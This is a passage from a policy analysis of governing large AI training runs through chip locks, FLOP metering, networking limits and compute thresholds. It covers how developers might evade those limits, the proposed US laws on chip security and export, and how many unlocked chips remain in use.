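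Chips in large clusters also break down, and replacing one means changing a group that is supposed to stay fixed. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identities of other chips before exchanging data. A regulator caps how many partners a chip may have and can raise or lower the cap later. Encryption could enforce the cap. Petrie and Aarne outline a protocol in which the guarantee processors request permission to connect from an outside body, which sends them only the keys of approved partners. A chip outside the group might intercept the traffic but couldn't read it. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting everything on the H100's fast links would take about 3% of its computing power.

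O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might need to compromise only a few devices to get around networking limits, whereas getting around licenses would mean breaking the lock on every chip. The compromised devices could then carry averaged gradients from one pod to another.

Lucid Computing proposes a version that needs no changes to the chips. It would divide them into pods, each a rack of 72 GB200 processors, with equipment at the edge of each pod limiting traffic to 1 gigabit per second in each direction. A separate router would send each request to a random pod, so that pods couldn't easily pass work to one another. The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. Raising the limit to 10 gigabits per second would cut that multiple to 35. An AI model produced the estimate, and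 nobody has built the system or tried to defeat it. The company concedes that its guarantees are weaker for models smaller than the one in the estimate.

Ansari rates networking limits on the chip as speculative and limits on outside equipment as near-term. He found no analysis of what bandwidth limit would block frontier training without affecting other supercomputing. These limits are still proposals. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a US policy proposal, includes fixed sets among the mechanisms that the Commerce Department could require on exported chips. The proposal would allow more time for mechanisms that still need years of research.

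### Counting FLOP as the data moves

Guarantee processors could measure the training run itself. Petrie and colleagues propose that every intermediate result come with a signed receipt for the computation that went into it. Someone could then trace a finished model's receipts back to its random starting weights and add up the computation they record.

Simple addition would count some work twice. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip that does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip kept one running total, the second would report 3,000. The first would then add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips together did only 3,000.

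Their solution is a log with a separate line for each chip:

1. Each chip switches off and on, which clears its memory. Its guarantee processor then creates a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.
2. The processor counts the chip's FLOP and attaches its whole log to any data the chip sends.
3. The receiving processor compares the incoming log with its own. It adds any chips it hasn't seen and, for each chip that appears in both, keeps the higher count.

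In the example, the first chip gets back a log that lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for its partner. It identifies its own line and doesn't add it again. For a cluster of a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange.

This method also distinguishes training from most inference. Racks serving different customers don't exchange data, so their logs never merge. At the example's rate, a group of 72 H100s working alone would take 110 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, while 29,000 chips training one model, with their logs merged, would reach it in 100 days.

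The accuracy of the count depends on the information about data from outside the cluster. A developer could stop a run just below the threshold, save the weights, and load them into a "new" run as if they were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest two defenses. An auditor could inspect the data, perhaps by sampling it, and certify that people produced it. Alternatively, the processor could reject any data that isn't provably several months old. They estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in stages. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely, but the log would record how much had accumulated.

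Ansari concludes that metering inside the chip still requires R&D, and the same is true of this whole scheme. The scheme also needs a guarantee processor on every chip in the run, because work done on a chip without one would enter the log as unexplained data with no FLOP count.

### Defining high-risk training

Size is the easiest test to apply, because a developer can calculate a run's FLOP before starting it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the total FLOP in a run and the FLOP per second that a cluster can perform. US Executive Order 14110 used both measures. Besides its rule for large runs, it required reports on clusters with fast internal networks that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak. A capacity test can identify a cluster before it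 trains anything, but the owner of a smaller cluster can reach the same total FLOP by running it for longer.

Existing laws set thresholds for general-purpose models that differ by a factor of ten. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations, as the revoked US order did, while the EU uses 10²⁵. Crossing any of these thresholds triggers duties such as reporting or managing risks, but none of the rules requires a permit before training.

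| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Licenses of 10¹⁵ cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Executive Order 14110 (revoked), for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 29 | 425 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 2,900 | 42,500 |
| 10²⁶ | Executive Order 14110 (revoked), for other models; California and New York laws | 29,000 | 425,000 |

The order defined risk partly by subject, setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. The argument for this is that a model trained on genetic sequences could be dangerous at a size where a chatbot would be harmless. Ansari cites work by Puri, which found that models far below current thresholds can pose serious risks, but that lowering the threshold for everyone would disrupt much ordinary academic and business work. Lowering it only for a few subjects avoids some of that disruption.

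A rule against training on certain types of data is harder to enforce, though. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on such hardware, lists checks for this among the rules that chips might enforce. The receipts proposed by Petrie and colleagues could contain hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. If anyone alters the data, its hash changes. A developer can therefore use hashes to prove later which files it used, but somebody still has to open the files to learn whether they contain virus genomes. In a large cluster, only some of the chips may handle the input data, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

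A third test would be the developer's safety record. The authority could set a lower threshold for a company that had concealed an earlier run. An adjustable cap on connections would let it apply different limits to different owners. But a new company has no record. The test might also favor established companies, and Ansari worries that they could capture a body with central control over computing power.

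A mandate could combine the three by covering, for instance, any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, any run above 10²⁴ FLOP on listed biological data, and any run above a lower threshold by a developer with a serious violation. This would track risk more closely than a single compute threshold, but it would need better hardware. A pod of 1,000 H100s takes almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only 29 days to reach 10²⁴, so networking limits might enforce the first threshold, while the other two would need guarantee processors or inspectors.

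### Getting under the threshold

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new material, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used for the original training, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, cited by Ansari. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that is less than 10²⁴ FLOP, an amount 290 H100s could perform in 100 days. California's law addresses this by adding a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total. Guarantee processors could do the same automatically for weights that arrive with a receipt. Weights downloaded from the internet have no receipt, but a large model's weights take up too much space to pass as a small amount of unexplained data. At one byte per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 400 gigabytes.

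Once the hardware has flagged such cases, deciding what to do about them is hard. If the total includes the FLOP used to train the original model, everyone who adapts a large public model needs a permit, including a hospital that teaches it to summarize patient notes. Pistillo and Villalobos consider fine-tuning too widespread for regulators to track. If the total excludes the original FLOP, a developer with a few hundred chips can add dangerous skills to a model that somebody else paid to train.

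Distillation trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who trains a large "teacher" above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a capable "student" trained below it. That would defeat a rule that applied only to models on the market. Under a mandate on training, the teacher would at least need its own permit. The mandate would do less about a developer who buys answers from another company's licensed model. At about four bytes a token, a billion tokens of answers take up 4 gigabytes, a hundredth of the size of the weights in the fine-tuning example. A limit on unexplained data that would stop someone from loading a hidden model might still let a model's answers through.

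The meters work less well for reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training then makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Making the attempts is inference, so much of the work looks like serving customers and needs little communication between groups of chips. The receipts also have a gap, since Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the log could miss work on results that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at a chain of reasoning. If a developer discards nine out of ten attempts and sends only the remaining one, the log might leave out much of the computation that went into finding it.

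A developer can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Ansari cites the researcher Sara Hooker's argument that this can change how risky a model is without adding any training FLOP. Generating a hundred answers of 10,000 tokens each with the earlier example's 400-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or half an hour on one H100 at the example's rate, which is too little for any plausible threshold to cover. Petrie's crude clock-cycle license handles this case better than the more sophisticated meters because it limits all the work a chip does, including inference. But it could not block dangerous inference without also blocking harmless inference.

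### Training spread over distant sites

Networking limits rely on large runs needing fast connections, and newer methods are reducing that need. In DiLoCo and similar methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites exchange updates. Ansari reported in April 2026 that startups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. For one of these models, INTELLECT-1, the sites needed to exchange updates only once every 38 minutes.

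Such a model is still small. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. At about six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1,700 times less than 10²⁶. Krys and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, say it is unclear how far these methods can keep up with the frontier. The size of the updates is one reason for doubt. At one byte per parameter, an update for a 10-billion-parameter model is 10 gigabytes, which could pass through Lucid Computing's 1-gigabit-per-second limit in 80 seconds. For a model of 6 trillion parameters, the company's estimate for a current frontier model, the same exchange would take more than 13 hours. Lucid Computing adds that DiLoCo needs every site to hold a full copy of the model. For a model ten times larger, the training data in memory would fill at least 36 of its pods.

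Slow connections seem to hold back the largest models much more than medium-sized ones, so they help somewhat to enforce a threshold near the frontier but do very little to enforce a lower one. Al Ramiah and colleagues still include fixed sets among the tools for their pause button, but Ansari quotes their warning that the long-term usefulness of networking limits is "increasingly questionable".

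Licenses are less exposed, as O'Gara and colleagues note, because a chip needs one wherever it is. The receipts should also work across distant sites, since logs can be sent between cities as easily as between racks. A developer could try to hide the link between sites by passing off updates from one as outside data at another. Petrie and Aarne suggest that delaying such data by even a few seconds could meaningfully slow down anyone combining runs this way. That may be true of ordinary training, but INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, so a ten-second delay would have lengthened each cycle by less than half a percent. The volume of the updates would probably expose the developer sooner, since ten gigabytes per exchange comes to about 380 gigabytes of unexplained data a day.

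### What happens as algorithms improve

A threshold also weakens even if nobody tries to evade it. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A developer could then train it without a permit in 100 days, using 3,200 H100s instead of 29,000.

Locks would take longer than that to arrive. Petrie and Aarne allow 3.7 to 7.9 years for chips with guarantee processors to displace older ones. In that time, today's requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP would shrink at the same rate to between 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. Five H100s could perform the lower amount in 100 days. Progress may well not stay that fast for eight years, but even if the requirement only halved each year, it would fall to between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

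A fixed threshold still has some use in the meantime. The companies with the most computing power can use the better algorithms too, so new capabilities will probably still appear first in the largest runs. An authority that examined those runs would learn early what was possible, but it would have much less control over developers who reproduced the result two years later.

Opinion is divided even on whether to raise or lower the thresholds. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ with regular reviews. Developers keep using more computation, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year, including some that are no longer remarkable. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. An authority should raise the threshold if it wants to examine only the leading models,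 but has to lower it if it wants to keep a particular capability from spreading.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts meet regularly to revise the threshold and that regulators be able to act quickly on their advice. The EU AI Act partly allows this because the European Commission can change the threshold without full approval from Parliament. Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for changing it, and he cites a warning that revisions tend to lag behind changes in the algorithms.

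Al Ramiah and colleagues would choose the new figure using broad tests of what models can do. Suppose regulators had picked 10²⁶ FLOP because models trained with that much compute reached a certain score. If a new model reached the same score with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the regulators would lower the threshold to about that level, and then further to allow for errors in the tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't specify which tests to use. They oppose using tests alone to decide when to stop a run, because tests designed to find known dangers might miss new ones. A FLOP count also has the advantage of being available to the authority before training begins.

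An authority can use a training run's size to decide whether to examine it, and test results to decide whether it may continue. The *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* memo suggests that chips could require standard tests as part of the computation in any sufficiently large run. A developer could not then finish the run without carrying out the tests, although the authority would still have to decide what counted as a pass.

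The hardware also affects how easily a threshold can be changed. In a guarantee processor, the threshold would be a number in a settings file. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring fewer signatures for changes within an agreed range than for a full update. A Fixed Set has its limit built into the pod. If the authority had sized pods so that 10²⁶ FLOP took a year, and two years later the same capability took a ninth of the computation, it would have to split pods of 7,900 H100s into pods of fewer than 900.

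## Who the mandate would bind, and the laws that come closest

A compute threshold has no force until a law makes someone responsible for complying with it. A legislature could place that duty on the company that designs the chip, the seller or exporter, the data center operator, or the developer, who may only rent time on the chip. The wording in the table is invented because no known law imposes these duties.

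| Who has the duty | What the duty might read like | What could prove compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Put no AI chip above a listed performance on the market unless it has a chip lock that meets the standard | Tests of the design and of sample chips |
| Seller or exporter | Transfer no such chip unless it is lockable and the authority knows who will receive it | Sales and shipping records that list each chip's identity number |
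| Data-center operator | Host no covered run without a training permit, and host it only on lockable chips | Inventories, attestation from the chips, and customer contracts |
| Developer | Start no covered run without a training permit, and use only lockable chips for it | Training records, code and a count of the run's FLOP |

### What each duty misses by itself

The designer's duty is the easiest to check. A laboratory could test each model of chip once, and only a handful of firms would need to submit any. But the duty doesn't govern how buyers use the lock. If no other law required licenses, the designer could ship every chip with an unlimited license, and the lock would never stop anything. The rule also wouldn't cover chips already in use or those of a foreign designer who sells nothing in the country.

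Sellers know who bought which chip, and export law already places obligations on them. But a company that designs chips for its own data centers never sells them. Google trains its models largely on its own chips, so a rule on sales could miss some of the largest clusters. A rule on exports alone would miss even more, because it wouldn't cover chips that stay in the country.

A data-center operator can count its chips and request attestation from them, but it may see only part of a customer's job. Suppose the developer in the earlier example divides its run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally among four cloud companies. Each company hosts 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the compute threshold, and can truthfully report that it has hosted no covered run. Operators already have some duties of this kind. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a US Commerce Department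 rule of November 2026 can require an operator to get a license before supplying significant computing power to a company headquartered in China.

Only the developer knows how much work it has placed with all four cloud companies, and whether the run began from an earlier model's weights. California and the EU therefore put their duties on developers. But the developer also has the most to gain from a false report. If the law binds nobody else, the chips will still work without a permit, and the authority can only punish the developer afterwards.

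A mandate therefore needs at least the developer's duty, which limits training, and the designer's, which makes it possible to stop a developer who ignores the limit. The operator can then report on the developer's training with less reason to lie, and the authority can use sales records to decide where to look. The designer's duty would have to start years before the developer's, because a law can't reasonably require developers to use chips that hardly anyone has made.

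### Exemptions

A law could exempt a user from having a lock or from needing a permit. A university exempt from the lock could buy unlocked chips, which would stay unlocked if it sold them or a thief took them. If it instead had to buy lockable chips but got long licenses automatically, the authority could still stop renewing the licenses if the chips were found in a covered run. Automatic licenses would cause some inconvenience, even for a weather center that never trains a model, but they would keep exemptions from adding to the stock of unlocked chips.

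Consumer chips are the easiest to exempt. If a gaming card does a tenth of the useful work of an H100, a developer would need about 290,000 cards to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and the cards would exchange data slowly. But a mandate might set a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP for training on biological data, and 2,900 cards would be enough to reach that. The law would also need a definition of covered chips that manufacturers couldn't avoid by relabeling a product. The Chip Security Act borrows the classification numbers that US export controls use for advanced chips. If a training mandate did the same, officials who changed those categories for trade reasons would also change which chips needed locks.

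The law could exempt any owner whose chips couldn't reach the threshold within a year. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, this would exempt owners of fewer than about 7,900 H100s. A simpler exemption, for companies with up to 1,000 chips, would be easier to abuse. One owner could set up 29 companies and hold enough chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. To prevent this, the law would have to count the chips of related companies together, including any they rented.

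Most academic groups probably wouldn't need a research exemption, because they have too few chips for a covered run. The EU AI Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, but many of its duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market. A training mandate would apply before there is a product, when an AI company could describe almost any run as research. A safer rule would exempt specific kinds of computing, such as climate simulation, and still require a permit for a large training run at a university.

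Governments would probably want to exempt themselves. The EU AI Act leaves out systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, and an army is unlikely to let a civilian office decide whether its chips work. But a state laboratory can train a model as large as any company's, or pay a company to do it. One compromise would keep the locks but have a separate office with security clearance sign the licenses for secret projects. Other countries would have to trust that office, which would probably be a much bigger problem for a treaty than for a domestic law.

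### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. Congress's *Chip Security Act* (2025) is closer to the exporter's duty than to the other three. The bill, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced that May, would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require that advanced chips have location verification before they are exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would have placed no duty on a company that installed the same chips in Texas.

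The bill defined a "chip security mechanism" as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. This covers a chip lock, but also a tamper-evident seal on a server. The 2025 Senate text narrowed the choice with a separate requirement for location verification. One draft posted by the House Rules Committee widened it again by listing on-site audits and company certifications alongside location signals. An August 2025 draft, also from the House Rules Committee (2025), extended the deadline to one year.

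The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 replaced location verification with a more general requirement. As quoted by Rehman, it would require exported chips to have a mechanism that can, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliably verify whether somebody has diverted them illegally. Commerce would decide which mechanisms qualify. If it accepted periodic audits, exporters could comply without changing the chip.

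| | Senate text, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any approved mechanism that reliably detects illegal diversion |
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Deadline for assessing stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| What follows the assessment | Commerce must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate, within two years | Commerce may require them, within two years |
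| What triggers a report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Failure to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip, including evidence of tampering |
| Deadline for the reporting rule | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |

Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. That is possible, but the one-year deadline was already in the August 2025 draft, before the association's public objection in March 2026. If the act became law in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the basic requirement and until December 2030 to impose stronger ones, though it could act sooner in both cases.

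The change to tamper reporting may make the act stricter. The 2025 text required an exporter to report only if it had credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with. Under the committee's text, failure to confirm a chip's status is also a reason to report, once the exporter has had reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, so the government could learn of a chip that had only stopped responding.

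The 2025 text came closest to a lock in its instructions for the later assessment. Commerce and the Secretary of Defense had to study "workload verification methods", which could help show what a chip is computing, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include disabling them. For each method, officials had to estimate the cost, the effect on performance, the risk of new security flaws and how much it would cost to defeat the method at scale. Commerce could then have required a disabling mechanism on exported chips without another vote in Congress, although the study concerned smuggled chips rather than large training runs.

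The act would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

### The version in the defense bill

The act had broad support by the time negotiators considered it for the annual defense bill. It had passed the House committee 42 to 0, according to Representative Bill Huizenga's office in *UNANIMOUS*. *Tech* (2026), a July report reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office, said that senators planned to include the act in a package of amendments despite significant opposition from the technology industry. The House-passed defense bill contained no comparable chip provisions, as Kasanmascheff notes, so negotiators had to settle the matter between the two chambers.

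They reportedly did so on December 3, 2026, when the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave his approval. Eastland cites people familiar with the talks who said that the act and two related bills had undergone "minimal changes", but it isn't clear from which version. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were circulating revised language during November. One earlier revision, which the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June, added consultation with security and privacy experts and a report to Congress within 210 days.

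Eastland describes the agreed measure as a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring on chips sent abroad. This suggests that exporters will still have a choice of mechanisms, but it leaves open the deadlines and what the later assessment must cover. In the latest reports, from early December, the text was not yet public and Congress had not passed the final defense bill. Passage looked likely, because Congress has passed the annual defense bill every year for half a century.

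A training mandate would have to apply to chips at home as well as abroad, require a lock where the act accepts an audit, and make developers get a permit before a covered run. The act would still be a useful start, because Commerce would gain experience in setting security standards for AI chips. Commerce could also keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them, though neither version of the act requires it to.

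### Foster's plan to license chips

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, cosponsors the Chip Security Act but has wanted to go further since at least 2025, when he planned a measure to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. In November 2026, he announced that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Infobae, citing his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, companies would need licenses to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. Foster's party will control the House from January 2027, which should help the bill get a hearing.

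Foster's plan is the closest of these measures to a chip lock, but it wouldn't necessarily limit training. It is unclear from the published accounts whether his licenses would expire, how much work they would allow or who would issue them. If each license only confirmed that the chip's owner was an approved company, smuggled chips wouldn't work, but an approved developer could still use its own chips for a training run of any size.

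A training mandate would add an allowance that runs out and make renewal depend on a permit for the run. This might not require different hardware, since a chip that can check Foster's license could probably also check one that expires, if its designer had included a meter. Foster's bill might therefore create most of the technical system for a training mandate, even if Congress passed it only to stop smuggling.

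### The export draft of March 2026

In March 2026, the Commerce Department considered a different approach, setting conditions on exports by the number of chips ordered. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, citing Reuters, describes the draft. Buyers of 200,000 chips or more would have had to admit export-control officers to their sites and either invest in American AI data centers or offer security guarantees. Orders above 100,000 chips would have required assurances from a government. Even an order below 1,000 could have needed an export license, unless the manufacturer monitored the chips' use and disabled any means of linking them into a cluster.

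A bar on clustering limits training, because a single H100 would need about 7,900 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at the rate in the earlier examples. But under this draft, the bar would have applied only to small buyers who wanted to avoid applying for a license. A buyer of 200,000 H100s could have linked them all, after meeting the other conditions, and reached 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. A training mandate would instead leave most small buyers alone and require the largest ones to get approval for what they trained.

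As of early December 2026, the draft doesn't seem to have become a final rule. A press report reposted on SemiWiki described it as "far from finalized" and quoted the department as saying that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach they had used in Middle Eastern chip deals.

### Bills aimed at models

Other proposals would bind developers without requiring changes to chips. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a July 2026 bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or shutdown of models that cost $100 million or more to train. The bill exempts incidents that occur during red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior.

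The bill's $100 million cost threshold would cover models trained with roughly as much computing as the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's law. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $139 million. As computing got cheaper, a run would need more FLOP to reach the bill's threshold. If the price halved, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall below it.

A shutdown order also comes only after the model exists, and the company has to carry it out. A mandate would add a decision before training and a way to halt the run without the company's help.

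Representative Lori Trahan is revising another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum for safeguards on powerful models. Lau and colleagues report that her version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. The audits could give a licensing authority some of the evidence it would need, but the published descriptions don't include a training permit or a requirement for lockable chips.

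### Cost and competitiveness

The industry has so far argued mainly against tracking chips, because the Chip Security Act would require it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. Nvidia also disputes the need for them. In a statement reported by Infobae, the company described the diversion of controlled American chips as insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location verification could introduce weaknesses into the chips and endanger the American and allied systems that rely on them.

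Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. This is one lawmaker's account of conversations that nobody put in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm it. The company's announcement a few days before the December agreement is stronger evidence that location tracking is feasible. Nvidia said then that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software. Infobae cites a September 2026 finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that location signals were the cheapest of the options.

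Sponsors also argue that security can help exports. The 2025 Senate text says security mechanisms could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more foreign partners, and it would have required Commerce to recommend where controls could be more flexible. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast similarly said that a country that exports advanced chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Trump administration had engaged with lawmakers on the chip bills without endorsing them.

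A training mandate would cost more than tracking, partly because a lock can stop a working chip. At $2 per chip per hour, a licensing error that idled the 40,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would waste about $1.9 million of computing a day. The hardware would also add to the cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a 5% increase in rental prices under a regulation, which would raise the cost of the 145-day run from about $278 million to $292 million. A company that can afford such a run can probably afford the extra $14 million, so it may worry more about delays.

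For chip makers, lost sales could matter more than the cost of the lock. An honest foreign buyer might barely notice a location check, but might well refuse a chip that an authority in another country could stop and choose a slower one from a manufacturer outside the mandate. The sponsors' argument about larger shipments could persuade some chip makers to accept this risk.

That argument is much weaker for AI developers. They would have to pay for the locks and wait for permits but would gain no new customers, while a foreign competitor with unlocked chips could train without paying or waiting. A developer worried about competition would have little reason to support the mandate unless it also bound the developer's main rivals.

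## Chips already in use without locks

A developer that can get chips made before locks existed could avoid the mandate without breaking a lock. A rule that covers only new chips leaves the old ones working without licenses. The law could still forbid a covered run on them, but the hardware wouldn't stop it.

### How many there are and who has them

Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100 (*AI Chip Owners*). A million of Google's TPUv7 chips therefore count as 2.3 million. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch's data to put the world total at 20.2 million "chips", but the number fits Epoch's count of H100-equivalents for the end of 2025.

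Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of that computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. A US law could therefore cover most of that computing power without another country's help.

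The companies that train the leading models often rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all owned by cloud companies. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days, less than 2% of the number OpenAI was using.

### The share falls but the number doesn't

Suppose that every new AI chip is lockable from a certain day, and that the world's total computing power grows 2.5-fold each year. Unlocked chips then provide 40% of it after one year, 16% after two and 6.4% after three. Their share falls because the total grows, even though all of them stay in use.

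The assumed growth rate is close to the current one. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. The model requires the growth rate of the whole stock, which Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts at 2.6 times over the latest year. At that rate, the 20.2 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 would become about 53 million by the end of 2026. The table starts from that number and assumes that every chip sold from January 2027 is lockable. The last column shows what would happen if growth slowed sharply.

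| Years after the switch | Unlocked chips (million H100-equivalents) | Unlocked share at 2.6× growth a year | At 2.5× | At 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 53 | 38% | 40% | 67% |
| 2 | 53 | 15% | 16% | 44% |
| 3 | 53 | 5.7% | 6.4% | 30% |

Fifty-three million H100s could carry out about 1,800 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time, as easily in the third year as in the first. That is an upper limit, because the chips are spread across many owners and buildings. But a single owner with a thousandth of them would have enough for one run and most of the chips needed for another.

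Retirement would remove unlocked chips slowly because most of them would be new. If the computing power in use grows 2.6-fold a year, 85% of it would be less than two years old on the day of the switch to lockable chips. If every chip lasted five years, 85% of the unlocked computing power would still be working three years after the switch and 62% after four. The rest would be retired during the fifth year.

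How much this matters depends on which models the regulator is worried about. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, and that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued for three years, a run as close to the frontier as Grok 4 was would need 18 million H100s for 100 days. All the unlocked chips in the world together could handle about three such runs. But reproducing an older capability would get easier. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation to a third each year, as in the earlier example, a model that needs 29,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 in three years. Unlocked chips would therefore be much more useful to developers a few years behind than to the leaders.

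### Do 2026 growth rates change the timetable?

Ansari cites an estimate from the January 2024 CNAS report that locks would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread. If work began in January 2027, locks would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

If every manufacturer switched to lockable chips on the same day, those chips would provide 90% of all computing power after 2.4 years at current growth, and 98% after four. That would make four years look too long for the second stage, but new designs take over more slowly. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were on the market by April 2025, when smugglers were already diverting them, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). By mid-2026 they made up half of the world's peak computing power, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), which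 cites Epoch. If every chip sold had been a Blackwell, they would have reached half in about nine months. They took at least 14, partly because Google and others kept selling their own designs.

Fast growth also means that a delay in developing locks leaves more unlocked chips in use. If locks took 18 months to develop, there would be about 220 million unlocked H100-equivalents when the first lockable chip went on sale. If they took four years, there would be 2.4 billion. Growth may well slow before then, since Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. But even if the stock only doubled each year, there would be about 840 million after four years of development. Locks would then need 3.3 years to reach 90% of the stock, which is not far from the CNAS figure. The 2026 growth rates might therefore take a year or so off the time locks need to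 spread, but they are a stronger reason to shorten development.

CNAS suggests that a government could require the security features in new chips early and leave them unused until it needed them. The lock could come later as an update, so chips sold in the meantime wouldn't add to the stock that can't be locked.

### Adding a lock to a chip in use

Some existing chips may already have the features that Petrie's firmware lock needs: a firmware check at start-up, protection against loading older versions, and secure memory. Each chip also needs an identity number that the owner can't easily change, because otherwise one license would work on thousands of chips. A chip without one could generate a random number and store it in the secure memory.

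When installing the lock, the owner must also raise the chip's minimum-version counter, or the old firmware would still run. Petrie would verify this by attestation, using a report signed by the chip. If the report doesn't already include the counter's value, the manufacturer would need to add it. The factory can set the counter on new chips before they ship.

Petrie bases his case on the H100's published features. Google's own chips, which amounted to almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, are harder to judge from outside. CNAS says Google already uses security features on its chips to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised them, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they could support a lock. Google would sign the firmware that restricts its own training, so Petrie's proposal for an independent review of the design would matter more here than for chips that Nvidia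 sells to other companies.

The guard against old firmware starts working only after the owner installs the update. A chip that never receives the update has no license check, and the authority cannot add one remotely.

### Getting owners to update

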